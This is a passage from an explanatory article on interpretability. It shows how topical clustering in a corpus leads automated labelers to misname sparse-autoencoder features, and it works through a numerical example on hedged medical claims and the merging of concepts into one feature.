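# How topical clustering in training text misleads the labels given to learned features in language models

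## How does a learned feature get its name?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it. A token can be a short word, a fragment of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Every layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the numbers at any point in it are the model's internal activations.

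Nobody can read such a vector directly, so interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, looks for parts of it that have their own meaning. These parts are called features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, or a single unit of the network, that researchers study as one thing. A person or a second language model reads text on which the feature is active and gives the feature a short name, such as "Arabic script" or "Golden Gate Bridge". If the texts share a subject, the name may describe that subject when the feature encodes something else.

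### From activations to features

The obvious candidate for a feature is the neuron, a single unit in one of the model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. At each token, a neuron produces one number and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Neurons would be convenient to study if each had one meaning, but many appear not to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons gives each feature its own combination of neurons, so a single neuron helps represent several features.

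A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network for undoing this mixture. Its encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of numbers, one per feature, and its decoder rebuilds $\mathbf{x}$ from the list. Bricken and colleagues use these equations:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}_d)+\mathbf{b}_e\big)_i \qquad\qquad \mathbf{x} \approx \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_d + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

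Training sets the matrix $W_e$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}_e$ and $\mathbf{b}_d$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is that feature's activation at the token. Training lowers the error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on the activations, roughly $\lVert\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})$. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so only a few entries in the large dictionary are active at once.

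Bricken and colleagues learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from a one-layer model with 512 neurons. About eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest dictionary had 34 million features, and on average, fewer than 300 of them were active on a given token.

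A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained only on the model's activations, without feature names or the model's output. Bricken and colleagues point out that its features could in theory reflect patterns in the data that the model doesn't use. They checked this separately by changing features and observing the output.

Researchers have recently returned to studying single neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that most neurons they studied in a current model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, have one clearly dominant role. In the same month, November 2026, a post on *The Residual Stream*, the blog of the public feature directory Neuronpedia, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models. Like an SAE feature, a neuron has one activation value per token, so the same labeling procedure works for both.

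### From activating text to a label

At first a feature has only an index number. To name it, a researcher runs a corpus (a large collection of text) through the model, records the feature's activation at every token, and keeps the passages where the activation is highest, called the max-activating examples. A person or an automated labeler (a language model instructed to do this) reads these passages and writes a phrase, the label, describing what they have in common. Many papers call the label an "explanation" and the labeler an "explainer". The label can then go into a directory such as Neuronpedia, where users can search over 50 million features by the meaning of their labels.

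The labeler may read very little of the text that activates a feature. Neuronpedia's entry for feature 119906 in an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B lists a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each from the corpus SlimPajama, or about 3.1 million tokens. It reports that the feature is active on 0.046% of tokens, which is roughly 1,400 tokens if the percentage refers to the same sample. One of the page's two labels comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using a method with "top20" in its name, and describes explanatory or instructional text in material such as technical documents and tutorials. The other, from GPT-4o mini, is "sentences that explain the purpose of a document". Both labels are plausible, but they describe different sets of sentences.

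The corpus is a choice, and so is the amount of context shown around each peak. Another Neuronpedia entry, for a feature of the model Gemma-2-2B, draws on 16,384 prompts from a different collection, the Pile. Neuronpedia describes one of its own methods as showing the labeler 24 tokens around the strongest peak. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the corpus, the random draw of examples, the labeler and the wording of the label. Together these choices changed the labels' scores more than the design of the SAE did.

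For topics, the most important choice is which activating passages to show. There are good reasons to show those with the strongest activations. In the study by Bricken and colleagues, Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which their Arabic feature is active. That share is only 25% where the feature is barely active, and 98% where its activation is above 5. Strong activations also affect the model's predictions more, so a correct name matters most there.

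The passages that activate a feature most strongly lack variety. The research group EleutherAI compared sampling schemes in July 2024 and found that labels based only on the top examples were too narrow and did worse than labels based on examples from the whole activation range. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) explains that the top contexts are often so alike that the labeler settles on their literal surface pattern. Its recipe uses ten contexts, the five strongest and five sampled at random. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top examples plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and it writes and tests labels on separate sets of articles. Both recipes date from November 2026, so researchers now know that uniform examples are a problem. But if nearly all the text that activates a feature in the corpus is about one subject, sampling weaker activations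 adds more text about that subject.

Automated labeling is only a few years old. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label neurons. GPT-4 received the tokens of a passage with the neuron's activation beside each, and returned a short description. The team's employer, OpenAI, released labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2, but warned that the vast majority scored poorly on the team's own test. In October, Bricken and colleagues published pages for every feature in their dictionaries. These showed the activating examples next to the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely, so a reader could compare the two.

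Labeling features at scale then became affordable. EleutherAI estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost 1,300 dollars with the open model Llama 3.1, against about 200,000 dollars by earlier methods. Later changes have mostly given the labeler more information. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, describes a method for Neuronpedia that also shows the labeler which tokens the feature promotes and which tokens come right after the one that activates it most strongly. The labeler in *SAE Interprets MoE* is allowed to answer "Uninterpretable" instead of guessing. Tigges and colleagues use agents that run experiments on a neuron before describing it. Instead of naming features one at a time, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a model to turn a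 whole activation vector into a paragraph of text.

### Three claims in one label

A feature label such as "Golden Gate Bridge" is only a noun phrase, so readers can interpret it as different claims. It can be an activation claim, that text about the bridge activates the feature. It can be a representation claim, that the feature encodes the bridge, so its activation follows the bridge itself rather than something that tends to appear with it, even in text unlike the corpus. Or it can be an output claim, that the feature makes the model more likely to write about the bridge.

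Max-activating examples give direct evidence about the activation claim, but only for the corpus they came from. The other two claims need further evidence. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) makes a similar distinction between two tests. An observational test checks whether a neuron is active on all and only the strings that refer to the concept in the label. An intervention test checks whether the neuron is a causal link between that concept and the model's behavior. Twenty strong examples are not enough even for the observational test, because "all and only" also covers the passages that nobody looked at.

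A label can be true as one of these claims and false as the others. Suppose a feature is active on the word "until" where it introduces the state that ends an action, as in "stir until the sauce thickens". In the chosen corpus, nearly all instances of this construction come from recipes, as do the twenty passages that activate the feature most strongly, so the labeler writes "cooking instructions". The label is true as an activation claim, because cooking instructions activate the feature most in that corpus. It is false as a representation claim, because "sand until the surface is smooth" activates the feature just as strongly and "add two eggs and a cup of flour" does not activate it at all. It is also false as an output claim, because when the feature is set to a high value, words for end states ("dry", "ready", "smooth") become more likely and words for food do not.

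OpenAI acknowledged from the start that its labels described only what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. In its example, the label "active on periods" would fit a neuron signaling that the next word needs a capital letter, but also one keeping count of sentences. OpenAI added that even a high-scoring label could fail on unfamiliar text, since such labels are "simply describing a correlation".

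Researchers have since found many features whose output is hard to predict from the text that activates them. EleutherAI describes one that is active on function words and punctuation with no visible pattern but promotes the tokens "her", "she" and "herself". Lin describes a feature that an older method labeled "citation numbers". In the sampled text, the token where the feature was most active was always followed by "8", and the new label is "say 8". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, show a neuron that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automated label describes only the text that activates it and omits the name.

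Claims about what activates a feature and what it makes more likely often agree. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, a feature that is active on base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) also makes base64 more likely, and they could interpret all the features they found by either their inputs or their effects on the output. That model's only MLP layer feeds directly into the output. In a deep model, many layers can lie between a feature and the next token, so agreement needs to be tested for each feature.

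### Topic and topical confounding

A passage's topic makes many words and constructions appear together. A recipe, for example, mentions ovens and grams, gives commands, and uses the word "until". A labeler that finds all of these in twenty passages cannot tell from the passages alone which one the feature depends on.

Topical confounding is the error in which a label names a topic that co-occurs with what the feature responds to. Write $C$ for the property that the feature responds to, $T$ for the topic and $f$ for the activation. Two things hold at once in the clearest cases:

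$$P(T \mid \text{max-activating example}) \approx 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[f \mid C, T] = \mathbb{E}[f \mid C]$$

Nearly every example that strongly activates the feature is about the topic $T$, but once $C$ is fixed, the topic makes no difference to the activation. The labeler can see that the examples share a topic. To check that the topic makes no difference, the labeler needs passages with $C$ but without $T$, and the chosen corpus may contain hardly any.

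A topic word in a label does not prove that the label is wrong, because some features do encode a topic, at least in part. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that is active on "the" in mathematical prose and promotes words such as "denominator" and "theorem", so leaving mathematics out of its label would be a mistake. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2025) goes further and treats SAE features in general as thematic components. Labelers also sometimes leave out a topic they should have included. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a system for finding faulty labels, has a category called "Missed Context" for labels that omit a topic, domain or tone that the examples share.

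One Neuronpedia entry names the same feature after both a word and a topic. One labeler wrote "lens", and another described technical camera-equipment terms, most strongly "lens", with "aperture" and "focal" as related words. Testing the feature on sentences about contact lenses and tripods would help decide between these labels, because they predict different activations on those sentences.

Naming a feature is seldom straightforward in practice. Templeton and colleagues describe a "transit infrastructure" feature that activates strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. It activates weakly on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for which part. The feature may represent transport and also activate weakly on other things, or it may represent passing through or across something, which text mentions most often when discussing transport. Templeton and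 colleagues acknowledge that a label may slightly misstate what a feature does, and that the mismatch may be clearest where the activation is weak.

### Who relies on the names

People who use features to study data rely heavily on labels, because the labels are their findings. *Glyph* (2026) applies the method to clinical records. A language model compares twenty samples that strongly activate a feature with twenty that do not, then writes one sentence on what characterizes the first group. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains each verdict on a document by listing the features that contributed most, with their labels. If one of those features tracks a habit of phrasing but is labeled "travel writing", the detector may give the right verdict with the wrong reason.

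Steering depends on the output claim being true. A researcher who steers a model adds a feature's direction to its activations to change what it writes, and often finds that direction by the feature's label. Labels also appear in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps a model takes to reach its next token. On Neuronpedia, a user who hovers over a step sees the feature's label, and may interpret the whole chain of steps from these short phrases.

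Safety auditors search a model for hidden or dangerous behavior, and labels help them decide where to look. In a study of safety applications, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using the passages that activated them most, their automated descriptions and a readout of what each neuron adds to the output. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models. They also generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. An auditor with only the descriptions would be at a disadvantage. Suppose a feature responds to chemical names but is labeled "bioweapons" because the passages that activated it most came from news reports on that subject. A search for "bioweapons" would return a feature that is also active on shampoo ingredients, and a search for chemical names might miss it.

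## Why can a feature's strongest examples share a topic it does not encode?

A feature's strongest examples can all be about medicine even though the feature responds to a pattern that occurs in every subject. This happens if the pattern is more common in medical text and medical text also makes the feature a little more active.

### One feature in a million passages

Suppose a feature responds to hedged claims, statements the writer marks as uncertain, such as "the drug may reduce pain" or "the bridge appears to be sinking". Writers hedge on all kinds of topics, but more often on some than on others. Velldal (2011), in *Predicting speculation*, built a hedge detector from biomedical abstracts and articles. Annotators had marked 2,620 of the 14,541 sentences, or about 18%, as uncertain.

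Now take a corpus of a million passages, 5% of them medical. Let 20% of the medical passages contain a hedged claim, close to Velldal's figure, and 0.5% of the rest. The 0.5% is an assumption and probably too low for real text, but it turns out to matter little. The feature is active on every passage with a hedged claim and on no others. With $M$ for a medical passage and $H$ for a hedged claim, Bayes' rule gives the medical share of the activating passages:

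$$P(M\mid H)=\frac{P(H\mid M)\,P(M)}{P(H\mid M)\,P(M)+P(H\mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}=\frac{0.20\times 0.05}{0.20\times 0.05+0.005\times 0.95}=\frac{0.01}{0.01475}\approx 0.68$$

The feature is active on 10,000 medical passages and 4,750 others. Writers' habits alone have raised the medical share from 5% to 68%. Still, a labeler that read ten of these passages chosen at random would see about three on other subjects. The probability that all ten would be medical is $0.678^{10}\approx 0.02$.

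The medical passages are also easy to recognize, because words on the same subject appear together. Church, in *Empirical Estimates of Adaptation*, split news stories in half and counted the words in each half. In the Associated Press stories of 1990, "hostages" occurs in the second half of 1.5% of all stories, but in the second half of 56% of stories that have it in the first. Related words become more likely too, though by less. Words with little content cluster much less. "Kennedy" and "except" are about equally common, but when the word appears in the first half, its chance of appearing in the second rises from 1.2% to 27% for "Kennedy" and only from 1.6% to 4.9% for "except".

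Hedges are often words such as "may" and "might" that, like "except", aren't tied to a topic. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives the labeler the target token and up to 32 tokens before it. This window might contain "may" once, along with "patients", "dose", "placebo" and "mortality", so the labeler has one clue to the hedge and four to the topic.

### The strongest activations

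Suppose the activation on hedged passages outside medicine follows a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, and medical text adds 0.5 to the activation. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) supports using a normal distribution because it reports that a neuron's activations for a single concept are roughly bell-shaped. It also reports that the ranges for different concepts overlap.

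The extra 0.5 can come from geometry. A model with more features than dimensions can't keep all their directions at right angles, so the part of the activation vector that represents medicine may also point slightly in the hedging direction and raise the feature's activation. Templeton and colleagues found that features with similar directions tend to have related subjects. Their immunology feature has neighbors for vaccines, particular diseases and organ systems. They suggest that overlap between directions may be one reason features activate weakly on unexpected text, and the same overlap would add to strong activations. In the example, the medical contribution is too small to activate the feature by itself, so the feature stays inactive on medical passages without a hedge.

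Suppose the labeler receives only passages with an activation above 2.0. That is two standard deviations above the medical mean of 1.5, and 2.28% of a normal distribution lies that far out. For the other passages it is four standard deviations above the mean, which only 0.0032% exceed. So about 228 of the 10,000 medical passages pass the cutoff, while the expected number among the 4,750 others is 0.15:

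$$P(M\mid H, f>2.0)=\frac{10{,}000\times 0.02275}{10{,}000\times 0.02275+4{,}750\times 0.0000317}\approx 0.999$$

Ten passages from above the cutoff are all medical about 99% of the time. Lower cutoffs give less extreme results:

| Activation | Medical passages | Other passages | Medical share | Chance that ten are all medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0 | 10,000 | 4,750 | 68% | 2% |
| above 1.0 | 9,772 | 2,375 | 80% | 11% |
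| above 1.5 | 5,000 | 108 | 98% | 81% |
| above 2.0 | 228 | 0.15 | 99.9% | 99% |

A larger corpus makes this worse. The twenty strongest of a million passages lie above roughly 2.2. With ten million passages the threshold is higher, so the top twenty are even more uniform.

The result depends mostly on the extra 0.5. Without it, the medical share would be 68% at every cutoff, and ten strong examples would be no more uniform than ten random ones. The unevenness of the corpus hardly matters once the boost is included. If hedged claims were equally common in all subjects, only 5% of the activating passages would be medical, but the share above 2.0 would still be 97%. In the uneven corpus, halving the boost to 0.25 still gives a medical share of 99% above 2.0, and ten strong examples would all be medical about 90% of the time.

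The medical share also depends on the shape of the distributions. As the cutoff rises, the share approaches 100% if they are normal, but levels off at about 97% if they are Laplace distributions, which have heavier tails, with the same means and spread. At 97%, all ten of the top ten examples would still be medical about three times in four.

The strongest examples also need not be the clearest hedges. *Why the tails come apart* (2015) explains that when one quantity predicts another, extreme cases of one are seldom equally extreme in the other. Height helps in basketball, but thousands of American men taller than the average NBA player are not in the NBA. In the example, suppose that the spread in activation reflects how heavily a passage hedges. An astronomer's cautious sentence, three standard deviations above the mean, reaches an activation of 1.75. About 1,600 medical passages have higher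 activations, and nearly all of them hedge less heavily.

### Why the labeler cannot work it out

Ten hedged medical passages may all fit many labels, including "medical text", "hedged claims", "hedged claims about treatments", "reports of clinical research" and "cautious formal prose". To reject "medical text", the labeler would need a passage for which that label predicts the feature's activity wrongly. This could be a hedged claim about bridges, which activates the feature, but choosing the strongest examples has removed such passages. It could also be a medical passage without a hedge (a same-topic negative), which does not activate the feature and so cannot appear in a prompt made up only of activating passages.

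The agreement among the ten passages is almost no evidence for the topic, because they are among the feature's strongest examples. Ten such passages would all be medical 99% of the time if the feature responded to hedged claims of all kinds, and 100% of the time if it responded only to hedged medical claims. The agreement can look like strong evidence because, in a random draw from everything that activates the feature, those chances would be 2% and 100%, which would favor the medical label by about 49 to 1. Correcting for this requires knowing how often each subject contains hedges and how much the topic adds to the activation, and the labeler normally has neither figure.

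Labelers often also see which tokens activated the feature. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) marked these tokens and listed their activations after each passage. If the marks fall on "may" and "suggests", a capable labeler will probably mention hedging, which avoids the crudest form of the error. But it may still write "hedging words in medical research", and nothing in the ten passages shows that "in medical research" is unnecessary. The marks also don't show whether the feature responds to the word itself or only to its use as a hedge. Velldal notes that more than 85% of the hedge words in the biomedical collection also occur there in other uses, such as "appeared" in "The effect appeared within 30 min".

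The instructions can also push the labeler toward the topic. Paulo and colleagues' prompt asks it to "describe the text features that are common in the examples", and a shared topic is common to all of them. The prompt also includes a worked example with three short passages in which only the idioms "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" are marked. The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment." All three passages sound cheerful, and without an idiom in gloomy text for comparison, nobody can tell whether the cheerfulness matters. The labeler learns from this example to include shared background in the label.

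*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a feature with this problem. The four completions (texts written by the model) on which it was most active all came from introspective prompts, and labels based on them described a topic. The experimenters then raised the feature's value while the model answered six mixed prompts, and had twelve of the resulting completions labeled without saying where they came from. Both new labels described a contemplative framing "applied indiscriminately to any topic". The original completions could not have revealed this, because introspective framing can't be distinguished from introspective content in a text that has both. The feature may therefore encode a framing rather than a topic, but this is only one feature, and the new labels describe its effect on the output at a very high setting. They don't prove that it responds to the same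 framing in ordinary text.

### Sampling weaker activations

Some labeling recipes also include weaker activations. Researchers have argued about how much these matter since Templeton and colleagues named features in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. They drew the examples they displayed for each feature from the twenty texts that activated it most strongly. The critique *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fits its feature only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the total by an estimate from the published graph. Anthropic's own rating method rated the text at the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge.

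Anthropic had also published random samples of weaker activations, but took them from evenly spaced intervals between zero and the maximum. The critique argues for deciles, which each contain a tenth of the activations, or at least a note of how many activations each interval contains. In the hedging example, passages above 2.0 are about 1.5% of all activating passages. With evenly spaced intervals, they would still supply as many examples as an interval containing thousands of passages, which would mislead readers about what usually activates the feature.

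Templeton and colleagues had acknowledged that their features become less specific at weak activations, but this did not worry them much. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence, or a feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones. They had also seen that setting very weak activations to zero can make features more specific without making the SAE's reconstruction much worse. The largest activations also affect the model's behavior most. A reply to the critique agrees that strength matters and suggests weighting each activation by its size. That is reasonable, but it wouldn't justify the label "medical text" in the example, because weighting raises the medical share only from 68% to 76%.

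Weak activations can have a larger total effect than strong ones because there are so many of them, even if each has less effect on its own. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect in image models. The inputs behind weaker activations were often very different from those behind the strongest ones and could not be reliably predicted from them. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) cites an earlier finding that 31% of neurons in an image model respond to unrelated concepts at their highest activations, and reports a figure of about 85% over the whole activation range. These percentages may not carry over to SAE features in language models, but they are a good reason not to assume that a feature's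 weak activations respond to the same concepts as its strong ones.

It is hard to tell whether a weak activation is noise or part of what the feature encodes. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest examples are about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones include troops sent to Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature activates weakly on "shuttle" outside the context of space, and on "enterprise" where it means the aircraft carrier rather than the Space Shuttle. The paper describes such weaker activations as noisier. They could also mean that the second feature partly responds to the words "shuttle" and "enterprise" themselves, and responds to them most strongly in text about spaceflight.

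The hedging example has the same ambiguity. When the activating passages are sorted by activation, the strongest quarter is 99% medical, the next 92%, the next 65%, and the weakest 15%. So most of the evidence against the medical label is in the weakest quarter, where a researcher most expects noise. Paulo and colleagues tell the labeler in their prompt that it needn't mention uninformative examples. If the labeler mistook the hedged sentences about bridges for noise, it would leave out the passages that could correct the medical label.

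Even so, EleutherAI found that including weaker activations improves labels on average. Paulo and colleagues tested labels for more than 500 features on inactive passages and on activating passages from all ten deciles. Labels based only on the strongest examples were better at excluding inactive passages but missed more of the activating ones, especially the weak ones. One such label described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff" and "Buffy". With this label, a scorer correctly judged whether a passage activated the feature 93% of the time, up from 74%. EleutherAI had noted that some improvement is expected when the labeler's examples and the test passages come from the same distribution.

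For some features, a wider sample makes the label worse. Given the strongest examples of another feature, the labeler wrote a clear label about food, often leftovers, that was 89% accurate in the same test. With random examples from the whole range, it missed the pattern and wrote about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity. That label was 54% accurate, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. This is one reason to combine the two kinds of example.

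In the hedging example, ten random activating passages are far better than the ten strongest, because the chance that they are all medical falls from 99% to 2%. But the mix of topics still depends on luck, and about 12% of such draws contain at most one non-medical passage. When van der Ben and colleagues tested the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw of examples alone accounted for 59% of the variance in a score that compares predicted with actual activations.

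Even a perfectly representative sample would be 68% medical, and reading a thousand random passages instead of ten would only measure that share more precisely. Adding the strongest examples raises the share again. The method in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses ten top examples and five from each quarter of the activations. It would give the labeler about 24 medical passages out of 30, which "mostly medical research" would fairly describe.

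Comparing the sample with the whole corpus would not reveal the error either. Medical passages are about fourteen times as common among the activating passages as in the corpus, so the feature does correlate with medicine. Comparing the sample with hedged passages in general would help, because those are also 68% medical, but a labeler can do this only if hedging is already a candidate label. Otherwise, the labeler needs different text, either chosen to balance subjects or taken from a corpus with another mix of topics.

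### When the topic belongs in the label

A small change to the example could make a topical label correct while leaving the ten strongest passages much the same. If the feature were inactive on hedged claims about bridges and elections, the correct label would be "hedged medical claims". If it were also active on plain medical statements such as "the drug reduces pain", the correct label would be "medical text".

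The feature in the example falls in between, because the topic affects how strongly it activates but not whether it does. The best label would be "hedged claims, most strongly in medical text". For someone who uses only activations above 2.0, "hedged medical claims" is accurate for 99.9% of the passages in this corpus. That label would still work poorly for a collection of legal opinions, where the feature would activate on every hedge but seldom reach 2.0.

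Van der Ben and colleagues similarly allow that a feature may be specific to one domain if its label scores differently on Wikipedia than on a general collection. Templeton and colleagues tested this directly for a feature that was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a Python program. The feature was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme programs, but not on typos in English prose, so its label needed to mention code. They called it "Code error" rather than "typo" because it was also active on division by zero.

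## Can the training text make the feature itself a topic?

The label "hedged medical claims" is accurate for a feature that is active only on such claims, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn that feature even if the language model has no such concept. The model may represent hedging in one direction and medicine in another, and the SAE may merge the two because they often occur together in the SAE's training text.

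In topical confounding, the feature is narrow and the labeler adds a topic that doesn't belong. With a merged feature, the topic does belong in the label, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the language model itself represents hedged medical claims as a single concept. Hedged sentences about bridges help distinguish the two cases, because they activate a narrow hedging feature but only partly activate a merged one, if at all. Better examples can correct the label of a narrow feature, but separating merged concepts requires a different SAE, perhaps one trained on other text.

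### The argument that features are topics

Girrbach and Akata argue that we should expect SAEs to find themes, because training an SAE amounts to fitting a topic model. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of themes. The classic example is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which models each document as the result of two random steps. First, the document is assigned topic proportions, such as 70% medicine and 30% statistics. Then, for each word, a topic is drawn in those proportions, and the word is drawn from that topic's own list of word probabilities. Fitting the model means inferring the topics from the words. LDA ignores word order, so the topics depend entirely on which words occur together.

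Girrbach and Akata's continuous version replaces the words with vectors. It describes a document's embedding, a single vector that represents the whole text, as the sum of many small contributions plus noise. Each contribution comes from a topic drawn at random according to the document's topic proportions. The contribution's direction is close to that topic's average, and its strength is random.

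The derivation then assumes that a document has a very large number of tiny contributions with a finite total, and that all contributions from one topic point in exactly the same direction. It also assumes that the total strengths of the topics are independent of each other once the proportions are fixed.

Write $a_k$ for the total strength of topic $k$ and $W$ for the matrix whose columns are the topic directions. The embedding $D$ is then $Wa$ plus Gaussian noise, which makes large squared errors unlikely. The strengths follow a Gamma distribution, and with one choice of its parameters, the probability of a large total falls exponentially. The most probable strengths for a given embedding are those that minimize

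$$\mathcal{L}(a)=\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert D-Wa\rVert^2+\beta\sum_k a_k,\qquad a_k\ge 0.$$

This is the SAE loss, whose second term is an L1 penalty on the activations. The feature activations take the place of the topic strengths.

The resulting topics are good. Girrbach and Akata trained SAEs with 3,072 features on embeddings from five collections of news, reviews and tweets, grouped the features into 50 to 500 topics, and compared these with topics from eight other topic models. A language model was given five of a topic's top twenty words and one word from another topic, and had to pick out the intruder. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54% of the time on the SAE topics and 45% on the best competitor's, where guessing would give 17%. With 500 topics, it succeeded 40% of the time on the SAE topics and 32% on the best competitor's.

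However, the method gives every feature a topical description, whatever the feature encodes. It removes common function words and learns a word list for each feature from the remaining words in the documents where the feature is active. A feature for hedged claims would get "patients" and "dose" on its list if it were active mostly in medical documents. Coherent word lists show that SAE features are useful for sorting documents by subject, but the lists would look much the same if many features encoded something that merely occurs with a subject.

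### What the shared loss proves

The derivation shows that a topic model can lead to the SAE loss, but so can other models, so the loss doesn't favor themes by itself. If a token's activation vector is a sum of feature directions plus Gaussian noise, and the strength of each feature follows its own exponential distribution, then the most probable strengths minimize the same formula. This is ordinary sparse coding, and the columns of $W$ can stand for anything, including a topic, a verb tense or an open bracket. The interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes SAEs that recovered the known features behind artificial data, and cites a proof that minimizing an L1 penalty can do this.

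One step of the derivation is also questionable. The strengths in a single embedding vary by chance around the document's topic proportions. The derivation ignores this variation, which is justified only if a parameter $\kappa$ is large, but it sets $\kappa$ to 1 to obtain the plain L1 penalty. At that value, the variation is so large that a document with evenly mixed topics would usually get most of its strength from only a few of them.

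The vectors also differ, because Girrbach and Akata's theory concerns embeddings of whole documents, while labelers mostly name features of single-token activations. Girrbach and Akata acknowledge that document embeddings also contain sentiment, length and style. Single-token activations must also carry information about the current word and the next one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) measured how much of a feature's total activation came from its top 30 tokens. The share was over half for 30% to 78% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. Themes should spread over many more words than that, though these were the top-ranked features in a study of reasoning, not a random sample.

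Girrbach and Akata conclude that individual SAE features are less suited to controlling a model, but steering experiments would need to test this. Whether a feature merges a concept with a topic depends on how often the two occur together and on how many features the SAE has.

### How a sparsity penalty merges two concepts

Till (2024) argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that an L1 penalty can reward an SAE for learning common combinations of concepts instead of the concepts themselves. The hedging example shows how this works.

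Suppose the model represents hedging and medicine as two perpendicular directions of length 1, each with strength 1 when present. An SAE has room for two features, and its penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the activations. With one feature per concept, a hedged medical passage activates both features at 1, so the penalty is 0.2. If the hedging feature is replaced with one that points halfway between hedging and medicine, the new feature can reconstruct the same passage alone with an activation of $\sqrt{2}\approx 1.41$, and the penalty falls to 0.14.

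The merged feature does worse on hedged passages about other subjects. It can rebuild only part of the vector, which leaves a squared error of 0.5 and brings the loss to 0.57.

| Passage | Cost with separate features | Cost with the merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged, medical | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Hedged, other subject | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Medical, not hedged | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Merging saves about 0.06 on each hedged medical passage and loses about 0.47 on every other hedged passage, so it helps overall only if the medical ones are at least eight times as common. The corpus in the earlier example had 10,000 hedged medical passages and 4,750 others, a ratio of about two to one, so separate features would do better. If the SAE's training text came mostly from medical journals, the merged feature would do better, though it would still respond to hedges about bridges at half the strength.

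More features don't necessarily solve the problem. An SAE with three features could keep hedging and medicine separate and use the third for their combination instead of a rarer concept, such as chess. Leaving chess out adds an error of 1 instead of a penalty of 0.1 whenever it comes up, so using the third feature for the combination gives a lower total loss if the combination is more than about fifteen times as common as chess. That feature would be active only on hedged medical claims, and labeling it that way would be correct.

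In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested Till's argument on artificial data. Each data point combined one of two features from one set with one of two from another, like a color and a shape, and all four combinations were equally common. The SAEs mostly learned the four combinations instead of the four features, whatever the learning rate or penalty. Some still did so when 75% of the data points contained a single feature. Penalizing features that point in similar directions, as Till had proposed, didn't help. The setup favors merging because it has only as many combinations as features. With larger sets, the combinations would outnumber the features and each combination would be rarer, so Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to recover the single features.

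Till applies the argument to the feature that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical prose. The model may have separate directions for "the" and for mathematical prose, which the SAE has combined. In a larger dictionary, this feature split into one for "the" in complex analysis and another for "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Till sees these as larger combinations that the SAE could represent once it had more features. Bricken and colleagues suggested instead that the model's own features are at least this specific. Both accounts predict the same activating examples and the same labels, so a labeler can't tell which is right.

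### Absorption and feature hedging

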